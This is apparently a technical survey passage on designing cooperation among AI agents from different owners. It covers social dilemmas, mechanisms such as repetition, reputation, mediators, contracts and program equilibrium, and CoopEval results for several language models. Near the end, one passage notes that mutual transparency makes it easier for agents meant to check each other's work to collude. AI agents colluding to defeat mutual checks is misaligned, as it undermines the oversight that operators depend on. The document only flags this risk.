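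One such pattern is the volunteer's dilemma, which *Coopshift* (2026) includes among its tests of language models. Everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer pays the full cost. Suppose two airlines each start with 1, and a transfer desk in London is worth 2 to each of them and costs 1 to staff. If GB Airlines staffs the desk, Air International gets 3 by not sending a clerk and 2 by sending one. If GB Airlines does not, Air International gets 2 by sending a clerk and 1 by not sending one. The agents have to settle who will staff the desk, and a rule that rewards every volunteer would pay for two clerks when one is enough.

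In a stag hunt, by contrast, each agent wants to help only if the other does. Suppose two airlines can offer a connection worth 2 to each, but only if each first spends 1 on changing its timetable. If both spend the money, neither gains by backing out. If only one does, it loses the 1 it spent. Mutual refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, so each agent needs assurance that the other will act.

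It is also easy to measure c over too short a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in three simulated worlds that looked like social dilemmas. In one, five agents ate mushrooms. A red mushroom gave 1 to the agent that ate it, and a green one gave 2 split among all five, or 0.4 each. An agent that chose green seemed to give up 0.6. But eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, so an agent that ate green ones later gained when the others ate the new ones. The agents were generally better off cooperating, so this world was not a social dilemma. Agents that trained with all five present from the start never learned this and ate almost only red ones.

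Another of the worlds was a real dilemma, because agents harvested apples that grew back only if some remained. Groups of two to four agents left enough apples for regrowth, but groups of five to seven stripped the trees. A designer who had tested the system with three agents would have missed the problem.

### Whether the result comes apart

The remaining question, whether the result is separable, decides between cooperation and collaboration. A result is separable if each part keeps its value when the other agent fails to deliver, and if someone can check each part on its own. Released seats are separable because either airline can count the seats it received and sell them whatever happens to the other seats.

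*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats ease of checking as a property of the task. An agent can delegate a mathematical proof or a formally verified program to a stranger because it can check the result automatically. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it calls for a trusted partner or expensive supervision.

The guaranteed ticket from Paris to Edinburgh fails the test of separate value, although anyone can check whether the flight from Paris landed on time. The airlines could make the result separable by selling two tickets and leaving the passenger with the risk of a delay. The system would then be simpler to build, but the product would be worse. So whether a task needs collaboration is partly the designer's choice, and cooperation is probably the better option where customers would pay little for the guarantee.

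### Four kinds of design problem

Tasks fall into four cases, depending on the degree of conflict and the kind of result. Conflict is low if the agents can help each other with little or no loss to themselves and have little to dispute. It is high if they are tempted to refuse to help, or if they disagree about how to divide the gain. The four cases exclude tasks in which no outcome is better for every agent than its fallback, and the agents should do those separately.

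| | Separable result | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conflict** | Two firms' robots fetch small packages from one warehouse. The problem is to keep them out of each other's way. | The robots carry a heavy package that both firms want moved. The problem is to fit their plans and timing together. |
| **High conflict** | Two airlines release spare seats. The problem is to make helping pay. | Two airlines sell a guaranteed connection. The problem is to agree on the shares of the fare and keep both committed while they plan the journey. |

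*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same distinction as the rows. It uses "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and "conflict" for such failures among agents with different goals. It recommends research on miscoordination in areas including communication, conventions and better models of other agents, and research on incentives, trust and governance to address conflict.

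The guaranteed connection is the hardest case because it combines two problems. Once both airlines have changed their timetables, neither gains by backing out, as in the stag hunt. But they can still disagree about the fare, and either may want to withdraw if its costs rise. The same two airlines may face all four problems in one week, so the designer should place tasks in the grid rather than pairs of agents.

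### Agents that decide for themselves

A designer cannot answer these questions in advance for an agent that will meet strangers. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained agents to judge when joint work was worthwhile. Their study belongs to ad hoc teamwork, the field that builds agents to work with unfamiliar teammates without prior arrangement. Most research in the field assumes that working together is always best. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compare the choice of whether to cooperate to sharing a journey with a friend, which makes sense only if both are going the same way.

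The model describes each situation using three sets of goals: those that reward the learning agent (G_ego), those that reward at least one teammate (G_teammates), and those that a single agent can achieve alone (G_solo). A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the learning agent and either rewards at least one teammate or can be achieved alone. In symbols, the worthwhile goals are G\* = G_ego ∩ (G_teammates ∪ G_solo). The model assumes that goals requiring cooperation always give higher rewards than solo goals.

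Suppose collecting any large fruit takes two agents, and the learner wants apples and plums. If the teammate also wants both, their goals overlap fully and the learner can go for either. If the teammate wants only apples, their goals overlap partially and the learner should ignore the large plums. If the teammate wants only oranges, their goals don't overlap and the learner should settle for small apples and plums, which it can collect alone. The learner sees only a noisy signal of the teammate's goals.

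The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. The best way to fetch an apple is the same for every agent, but whether to fetch one depends on who else is there. In the first stage, a neural network trains on recordings of simple rule-following agents. It sorts short stretches of behaviour into goals without labels and learns to imitate the actions that go with each goal. In the second stage, the agent learns by trial and error which goal to choose. A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the teammate's actions.

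The researchers compared both versions with three other methods. PPO is a general learning algorithm with no special features for handling teammates. LIAM predicts what a teammate will see and do, and OMG infers what the teammate is trying to reach. The researchers trained each method 20 times in each of two grid worlds and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes for each degree of overlap.

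In the simpler world, two agents could earn 1 each by meeting in a corner that rewarded both, or an agent could go alone to the centre for 0.2. All the methods did about equally well when the agents' goals overlapped fully or partly. With no overlap, agents using each of the methods sometimes went to a corner and waited for a teammate who had no reason to come. Agents using PPO chose correctly less than 30 percent of the time.

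In the harder fruit-collecting world, GRILL did much better than the other three methods at every degree of overlap. It chose worthwhile goals more than 90 percent of the time, while the others often went after fruit that would earn them nothing. But GRILL was too reluctant to cooperate, and passed up available shared goals slightly more often than the other methods did. Its advantage came mainly from not wasting effort, so a designer who cares most about using every chance to cooperate would have less reason to choose it.

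Predicting the teammate's actions helped most when the signal of its goals was poor. In the fruit world, GRILL-M earned 5.5 percent more than GRILL when the signal was clear, 95.2 percent more when it was very noisy and 142.6 percent more when there was none. All the experiments used two agents that could see the whole grid. An agent that shared a goal with its teammate gained nothing by holding back, so the results apply to finding a willing partner but not to social dilemmas.

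### Common errors

A better messaging protocol would not change the booking agents' payoffs, although designers sometimes treat opposed interests as a communication problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues more generally that shared standards can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict follows from what the agents are maximizing. A useful check is whether an agent would act differently if it believed the other's message. In the stag hunt it would, so a message may be all the agents need.

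The opposite mistake is to build payments and penalties for agents that are only getting in each other's way. For example, two robots that keep reaching for the same small package just need a rule about who goes first.

Another error is to require a shared goal when a trade would be enough. The rule that Taylor-Davies and colleagues use does this, because it treats a large apple as unobtainable if the teammate wants only oranges. The two agents could collect an apple together and then an orange, and both would gain. Whichever agent got its fruit first would be tempted to leave, so the designer would have to give that agent a reason to return the favour, as with the spare seats, rather than look for a shared goal.

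Finally, a designer may reward the parts of a joint outcome as if they were separate. Suppose each airline's agent earns a bonus for flights that depart on time. If the plane from Paris is late, GB Airlines' agent earns its bonus by sending the Edinburgh flight off without the connecting passengers, who then have to spend the night in London.

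## Changing the rules so that helping pays

A cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules of an interaction that makes cooperation a rational choice without changing the agents' goals. A platform operator can use one even when the agents belong to different owners, because changing the platform's rules does not require access to the agents. Tewolde and colleagues add that a mechanism must leave the agents free to act as they could before and must not bring in outside payoffs, so a subsidy from the airport for released seats would not qualify.

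They also list some devices that do not resolve social dilemmas: non-binding talk, a public commitment by one agent before the other chooses, and a third party that only recommends actions. With any of these, refusing to help is still the better choice.

Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts work, at least in theory. How they work can be illustrated with the airlines' hypothetical numbers. An agent that helps loses c = 1 and the other gains b = 2, and each gets 1 if neither helps.

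### Repetition

Suppose the same two booking agents meet again and again, and after each round there is a probability w that another follows. Both use a strategy called grim trigger. Each releases its seats as long as both have always done so, and after any refusal it refuses for ever. An agent that is thinking of refusing can work out whether it would gain:

1. Refusing now raises its payoff in this round from 2 to 3, a gain of c = 1.
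2. In every later round both agents refuse, so it gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of b − c = 1 each time.
3. The expected number of later rounds is w + w² + w³ + …, which adds up to w/(1 − w).
4. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when (b − c) × w/(1 − w) ≥ c, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

For the airlines, c/b is one half. If w is 0.8, an agent can expect four more rounds after this one, so it gets 10 in total by helping throughout and 7 by refusing (3 in this round and 4 over the later ones). If w is 0.3, it gets about 2.9 by helping and 3.4 by refusing, so the threat is too weak to make helping the better choice.

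A threat works only if the agent would carry it out. Here it would, because once GB Airlines' agent refuses for ever, Air International's agent gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its strategy at any point in the game, even points they never expect to reach.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the same ratio for tit-for-tat, a strategy that helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat can resist being displaced by agents that always refuse to help only if w is greater than c/b.

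Repetition works without an outside authority, but each agent must be able to recognise its partner and see what the partner did. The agents must also not know which round is the last. If both know that the tenth round is the last, neither risks losing future help by refusing to help in that round. Helping in the ninth round then can't secure help in the tenth, so they refuse in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

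Mistakes are a more common problem. Suppose a software fault makes Air International's agent refuse to help once. Under grim trigger, that ends the help for good. Under tit-for-tat, GB Airlines' agent refuses in the next round while Air International's agent helps, and they keep swapping roles until the relationship ends or another mistake breaks the pattern. Each agent's payoff alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 per round instead of 2.

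Nowak describes two strategies that recover from an accidental refusal. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. After the software fault, both agents refuse for one round, do badly, and go back to helping. "Generous tit-for-tat" copies the partner's last move, except that it still helps after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is one half for the airlines.

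Forgiveness also reduces the penalty for deliberate refusal, and with the airlines' numbers, agents can afford little of it. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that refuses on purpose gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round if there is one, so it benefits whenever w is below 1. Two rounds of mutual refusal would deter it when w is 0.8, because the expected loss would be 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Under generous tit-for-tat with the same w, an agent can forgive at most 37.5 percent of refusals before refusing becomes worthwhile. Nowak's figure of one half is safe only when another round is practically certain. A designer should therefore estimate how often the system will make mistakes before deciding how harshly agents should respond to them.

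### Reputation

If partners change every round, an agent that is refused help can't punish the refuser by refusing it later, but the refuser's next partners can if they know what it did. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde gives the example of an online marketplace where new buyers check a seller's ratings.

Suppose many airlines' agents meet in random pairs, and each helps unless it knows that its partner is a refuser. Let q be the probability that an agent knows its partner's record. An agent that follows this rule gets 2 per round. One that always refuses gets 3 when its partner doesn't know its record and 1 when its partner does, which averages 3 − 2q. Helping is therefore better when q is above one half. The general condition is Nowak's rule for reputation, q > c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what its partner gains. If only 40 percent of partners know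 a refuser's record, the refuser averages 2.2 and does better than the helpers. If 80 percent know it, the refuser averages 1.4.

Nowak's rule doesn't account for an agent that stops playing before others can respond to its record. If the probability of another round is w, the calculation used for repetition gives the condition wq ≥ c/b. When w is 0.8, the airlines' agents need to know at least 62.5 percent of records.

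The contents of the record also matter. Suppose it lists only whether an agent helped, and Air International's agent meets a known refuser. Refusing would save 1 now but put a refusal on Air International's own record, which could lose it 2 in the next round. So its agent helps, and the refuser goes unpunished. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes this dilemma for "image scores", which sum up an individual's past behaviour. Withholding help from someone with a low score harms one's own reputation, but helping them erodes cooperation.

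An agent that helps everyone, including agents that refuse to help, is a second-order free rider, because it benefits from a system of punishment without taking part in it. Its own record looks perfect, so other agents can notice the problem only if they know whom it helped and whether that partner deserved help. Whether the partner deserved help depends on whether its earlier refusals were justified, which in turn depends on the records of its own partners. Tewolde and colleagues' strongest result on reputation therefore requires records that go all the way back.

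A shared register can condense this history into a single label for each agent, good or bad. After each meeting, the register updates an agent's label based on what the agent did and its partner's label. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) proposes a rule under which an agent earns a good label if it helps a good partner or refuses to help a bad one, and a bad label otherwise.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calls a rule like this a second-order norm. A first-order norm depends only on the action, and a third-order norm also depends on the agent's own previous label. The most studied norms are eight cooperative ones known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, good agents help each other, an agent that refuses a good partner gets a bad label, a good agent can refuse a bad partner without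 losing its label, and a bad agent can restore its label by helping a good one. Only four of the eight assign a bad label for helping a bad partner. The others don't need this penalty because a good agent that refuses a bad partner keeps both its label and the payoff it would have given up by helping.

Registers also contain errors. Let μ be the probability that the register assigns the wrong label. For stern judging, the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derive require (1 − 2μ)b > c, so the airlines' agents would keep following the rule as long as fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong. But if one label in ten is wrong, a tenth of the agents have a bad label at any time, and their partners refuse to help them.

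Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone sees the same labels. If each airline kept its own list, one airline could mistake another's justified refusal for an offence and punish it. Reputation also fails if an agent can escape its record by registering under a new name, so the platform has to check who owns each agent.

Roberts suggests avoiding complicated records by letting agents choose their partners, so that they can pick someone else rather than refuse anyone. In his model, image scores with random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection, but cooperation was almost complete when individuals could choose whom to help.

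### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that asks it to. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that agents may also decline and act for themselves. Tewolde compares this to drivers who let a navigation system choose their route, where the system can take into account the routes other drivers are likely to use.

The airlines' mediator publishes a rule that it will release seats for both agents if both delegate, but if only one delegates, it will refuse on that agent's behalf. The table gives Air International's payoff for each combination of choices, using illustrative numbers.

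| Air International's agent | GB Airlines' agent delegates | GB Airlines' agent refuses on its own | GB Airlines' agent helps on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Refuses on its own** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Helps on its own** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than refusing, and it is better by 1 if the other agent also delegates. It always beats helping alone. In game theory terms, delegating weakly dominates refusing, so an agent can safely delegate without knowing what the other will do. Both agents delegate, and each airline gets 2, even if they never meet again.

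The agents have to trust the mediator to follow its rule and give it enough access to their booking systems to act for them, but they do not need to share their plans or preferences with it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that any equilibrium a mediator can support can also be supported by a "minimal" mediator, which agents can only choose to join or not.

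Mediation is harder in larger groups. In the three-player common-pool game described earlier, a strict mediator contributes only if all three players delegate. A player that stays out then gets 1 instead of 1.5, so it has a reason to join, but one player with a faulty agent can leave everyone with 1. A lenient mediator contributes for any two players that delegate. Those two get 1 each and the outsider gets 2, so every player would rather be the outsider.

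Punishment may also hurt those who carry it out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with agents that reserve tables at restaurants of limited size. When one agent makes its own reservation instead of delegating the choice, a punishing mediator sends all the others to the same restaurant. That agent will probably get no table, but neither will many of the others.

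Groups of agents may also leave the mediator together, even when no single agent would gain by leaving alone. Ruling this out requires checking every possible group, and ten agents can form more than a thousand groups.

### Contracts

A contract changes the agents' payoffs by requiring payments between them that depend on what they do. Suppose the airlines agree that an agent that refuses to help must pay p to one that helps. If both refuse, neither pays.

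If GB Airlines' agent helps, Air International gets 2 by helping and 3 − p by refusing. If GB Airlines' agent refuses, Air International gets 0 + p by helping and 1 by refusing. In both cases helping is better when p is above 1. More generally, the payment has to exceed c, the cost of helping. With a payment of 1.5, the payoffs become (illustrative numbers):

| | GB Airlines helps | GB Airlines refuses |
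|---|---|---|
| **Air International helps** | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| **Air International refuses** | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |

Helping is now the best choice whatever the other agent does, and mutual help is the only Nash equilibrium. Both agents have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. If both help, no money changes hands. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same payment of 1.5 in an example where each payoff is 3 lower than the airlines'.

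The agents must commit to the payment before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with "gifting", in which agents can give away some of their reward but have not promised to. An agent that has already received the seats gains nothing by paying for them, so the equilibria stay the same. Separate promises are not enough either. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral commitments to pay do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In later designs, the agents accept a contract before it takes effect.

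Payments can also persuade one side to accept an outcome it would otherwise reject. In one of the simulations by Christoffersen and colleagues, slow cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1. The cars lose points by making way, so they have no reason to do it for free, but the ambulance can pay them and still be much better off.

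Someone must be able to tell who refused. If a court or payment service can prove only half of all refusals, the payment must be above 2 to have the same effect, because the refuser expects to pay only half the time. The payment must also matter to the agent. A booking agent that maximizes passenger numbers may ignore a fine that its owner has to pay.

Writing the contract can also be difficult. Willis and colleagues note that contracts that fix the agents' actions become burdensome if they must cover every situation, and that agents may bear a cost each time they write one. Contracts about payments are easier to write because they can leave the agents to work out how to do the job, but the agents still have to find a good contract. Christoffersen and colleagues tested learning agents in a simulated world where apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing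 by itself. Other agents could pay the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. With four or eight agents, ordinary training worked poorly. The agents did better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose.

A contract can be efficient and still very unequal. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total. But the proposer keeps the entire gain. Air International could demand a signing fee of 1, which would leave GB Airlines with its fallback of 1 and Air International with 3. If several agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed. A designer can limit the size of payments to protect the weaker side, though this may rule out some efficient contracts.

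### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove the same result for all four mechanisms in any game where the players choose once and at the same time. If some combination of actions gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the game, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round, and for reputation it requires the full chain of records.

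For the airlines, the equilibrium is mutual refusal and the preferred outcome is mutual help. The theorem also covers many other games, including the trust game described earlier. A partner that keeps the returns in that game gets 20 instead of 10 once, and then 4 instead of 10 in each later round. Repetition therefore sustains sharing when w is at least 0.625.

The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone plays the preferred actions, and if anyone departs from them, the others fall back on the original equilibrium. Each mechanism does this differently:

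- In repetition, the players fall back in all later rounds.
- In reputation, players fall back when they meet someone with a bad label. A player gets a bad label by departing from the preferred actions when all its partners were good.
- In mediation, the mediator plays the preferred actions if everyone delegates. Otherwise it plays the fallback for those who did.
- In a contract, every player that takes its preferred action collects a payment from each of the others, so the payments cancel if all do so. The payment is larger than anything a player could gain by departing. If the players reject the contract, they fall back.

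The threat is credible because the fallback is already an equilibrium, so no player gains by departing from it alone, and the threat is effective because every player strictly prefers the other outcome to the fallback. Tewolde and colleagues also let the players propose and vote on mediators and contracts, and the same reasoning applies to the vote. Each player votes only for the proposal that leads to the preferred outcome, because it expects the others to fall back under any other proposal.

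If agents see only their partners' own past actions, or only the last few rounds, the proof shows only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may depend on threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

### When good and bad equilibria exist together

The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it. Tewolde and colleagues note that always refusing to help and rejecting any contract is also a subgame perfect equilibrium in their version of each mechanism. If GB Airlines' agent always refuses, Air International's agent loses by helping it, however many rounds there are. If GB Airlines' agent will not delegate or sign, Air International's agent gains nothing by doing so alone.

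The mechanisms differ in how much an agent risks by trying for the good equilibrium. With the airlines' mediator, it risks nothing. With a contract that needs both signatures, signing is also safe, and once both have signed, helping is each agent's best choice whatever the other does. When the game is repeated, the agent that helps first loses 1 if its partner is a refuser.

How much that loss matters depends on w. Suppose Air International's agent must choose between tit-for-tat and always refusing, without knowing which of the two its partner will play. If w is 0.8, tit-for-tat is the better choice when the chance that the partner also plays it is above one quarter. If w is two-thirds, that chance must be above one half. If w is one half, tit-for-tat is never better, and it breaks even only if the partner is certain to play it.

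The condition w ≥ c/b is therefore only a minimum. Nowak gives two stricter conditions for strategies that spread through a population. For the airlines, w must exceed 2/3 for tit-for-tat to do better than constant refusal when half the population plays each. If differences in payoff only weakly affect which strategies spread, w must exceed 3/4 for a single agent playing tit-for-tat to have a better chance of taking over a finite population of refusers than it would by luck alone.

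A designer can make the good equilibrium easier to find, for example by offering one ready-made contract or by setting new agents to help in their first round. Tewolde suggests that it matters how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes. This might explain why the language models in *CoopEval* did much better with contracts and mediators than with reputation, although the theorem covers all three.

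### Agents that read each other's programs

An agent can also make its help conditional on what kind of agent it faces. People already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of a party to a legal contract, who commits to honour it if the other party does, and a shop that promises to match its competitors' prices. Such promises are not always good for others. If every seller in a market promises to match the rest, charging the monopoly price can become best for all of them.

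Programs can make much more detailed commitments, because one program can read another. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves. Suppose each airline submits a program that reads the other's program and then decides whether to release seats. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner would gain by submitting a different program.

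The simplest such program helps if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. If both airlines submit it, each gets 2. If only one submits it, the other airline is refused and gets at most 1. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium in a single meeting, without a mediator or payments. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to McAfee's work in 1984, long before Tennenholtz's paper.

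The main obstacle is recognising a willing partner whose program is written differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy would make the other refuse to cooperate with it. Two companies that write their agents independently will never produce identical text, so they would have to agree on a program in advance.

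One solution is for programs to look for proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) builds programs that help when they can prove certain facts about the other program. The simplest of them, FairBot, helps if it can prove that the other program will help it, and otherwise refuses. This looks circular when two copies meet, since each seems to wait for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the reasoning that resolves it:

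1. Let P be the statement that FairBot helps its own copy.
2. FairBot helps its copy whenever it finds a proof of P. So it is possible to prove, just from the code, that if P has a proof then P is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both help.

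FairBot never helps a program that refuses it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. A real program can't search forever, so it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report that two copies of FairBot with such a limit still help each other if the limit is large enough. They also checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, because if both players use programs that always refuse, neither gains by changing only their own program.

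Another solution is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does. If both did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having each program sometimes help without running a simulation. If two such programs meet and each does this with probability 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. The last program in the chain always helps, and the others copy it. Against such a program, one that always refuses gets help only a tenth of the time and earns an average of 1.2, while one that always helps earns 2. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

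Simulation works on programs that are too complicated to prove anything about, but it can require too many runs in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players, each simulation has to simulate two others. If each program helps without simulating the others a tenth of the time, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the number of runs can grow without limit. The rules must also specify what happens if a program never finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating this as a refusal to help.

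Results with real programs have been mixed. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better because they can read code without needing a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), LLM agents wrote programs that read and adapted to each other, and populations of these agents settled into approximate program equilibria.

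An LLM agent's choices depend on a large neural network, which companies rarely let competitors inspect. Even if GB Airlines published its agent's code, Air International would need to know that GB Airlines was really running it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability for each program the other might be. In their experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They consider transparency dangerous when agents are supposed to check each other's work, because it makes collusion easier.

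### Choosing a mechanism

If the same two airlines trade every week and can see which seats the other released, repetition may be enough, and it is easy to set up. If each airline deals with dozens of others, a shared register can serve the same purpose. Airlines that meet only once need a mediator, a contract or readable programs. A contract is the natural choice where a court or payment service can collect money from an airline that refuses to cooperate. A mediator fits better where payments are not possible but both airlines trust someone to release the seats for them.

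The mechanisms can also support each other. For example, two airlines that want each other's business next year may keep to a contract even if no court would enforce it. If no mechanism's requirements are met, the designer should expect the agents to refuse to cooperate and plan for each to work alone.

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, like the model cards that AI companies release. The card would list what the mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, how well a particular version performed, and what went wrong in tests. The table below covers the requirements.

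| Mechanism | Must the same partners meet again? | What must be observable? | Is a trusted party needed? | Must payments be enforceable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | Yes, with probability of at least c/b | The partner's past actions | No | No | One mistake can set off long retaliation |
| **Reputation** | No, but agents must keep meeting someone | Past actions towards others, and whether those others deserved help | Usually, to keep the records | No | Poor records punish the wrong agents |
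| **Mediation** | No | Who has delegated | Yes, with power to act for the agents | No | One agent that stays out can stop a whole group |
| **Contracts** | No | Who refused, with enough proof to make them pay | Yes, to enforce payment | Yes | The proposer may take most of the gain |
| **Readable programs** | No | The program that the other agent is really running | Usually, to confirm that it is the real program | No | Willing programs may fail to recognise each other |

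## How current AI agents behave under these rules

An LLM agent may fail to find the cooperative equilibrium that a mechanism makes possible, or may not expect other agents to play it. Tewolde and colleagues ran the *CoopEval* experiments to see how models behave in the same games when only the mechanism changes.

### How the experiment worked

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons step by step before it answers and one that answers directly. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o was the oldest.

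They played four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma with the airlines' payoffs, the trust game and the three-player common pool appeared earlier. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but a seller that names 4 against 5 earns 6. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.

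The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". Under the repetition and reputation rules, there was an 80 percent chance of another round, and the models saw what had happened in the last three. Under the mediation and contract rules, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. Every possible combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The averages are more informative than the results of any single match-up, because three runs are too few to conclude much from.

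Scores measure payoffs, not how often a model cooperated. They run from 0, the payoff when everyone refuses to help, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. A single model can score above 1 if others pay it under a contract, or below 0 if others exploit it. The table shows the average over all six players, with each game's published payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Common pool | All four games |
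|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| **Reputation, with records of earlier partners** | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

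Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always refused to cooperate, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the common pool, where it held back in about 80 percent of cases. This left it with an average score of −0.132.

### Why contracts and mediation did well

One good proposal was often enough, because all the players could vote for it. In the common pool, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent made helping at least as good as not helping, whatever the other player did. The trust game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83 percent of the time and the other models' between 50 and 67 percent.

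Mediation came second mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but then picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.243 under mediation, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. An operator that expects weaker models on its platform therefore has a reason to prefer contracts.

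One agent can do poorly even when the average payoff is high. In the common pool with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

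The ranking also depends on the problem. In a stag hunt that the researchers added, the simpler form of reputation produced an average payoff of 4.96 out of 5, while contracts produced only 4.33. Contracts may have been too complicated for GPT-4o and Qwen, which had trouble with the stag hunt when using them. Agents that only need assurance that the others will cooperate may do better with a simpler mechanism.

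### What happens when partners change

Repetition and the simpler form of reputation differ mainly in whether the partner stays the same. When partners changed every round, the average score fell from 0.587 to 0.321. It fell further, to 0.227, when the models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, although in theory this extra information should help.

The models punished bad records, refusing to help 80 to 100 percent of the time when a partner had just refused someone else. But they didn't reward good records, and helped a partner that had cooperated in the previous round less often than one with no history.

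In the common pool and the traveller's dilemma, models other than the two versions of Gemini held back or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds. Later partners saw these choices on the models' records and responded to them.

Tewolde suggests that the models had trouble using long histories to make decisions. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that they were unsure what the other player intended, including in 58 percent of cases under reputation. Shorter histories sometimes helped. In the prisoner's dilemma with the fuller records, showing two rounds instead of three raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54. But showing four rounds also raised it slightly, to 1.41, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

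Another possibility is that the agents had no agreed way to interpret a record, because the experiment did not include a shared register of good and bad labels. Tewolde warns that the results compare "specific implementations, not entire mechanism families", and that the vote on proposals may have helped mediation and contracts. The low scores therefore count much more strongly against showing language models raw histories than against reputation in general.

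### When owners switch to more successful models

Owners may replace an agent that earns little with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a calculation from evolutionary game theory. It works as follows:
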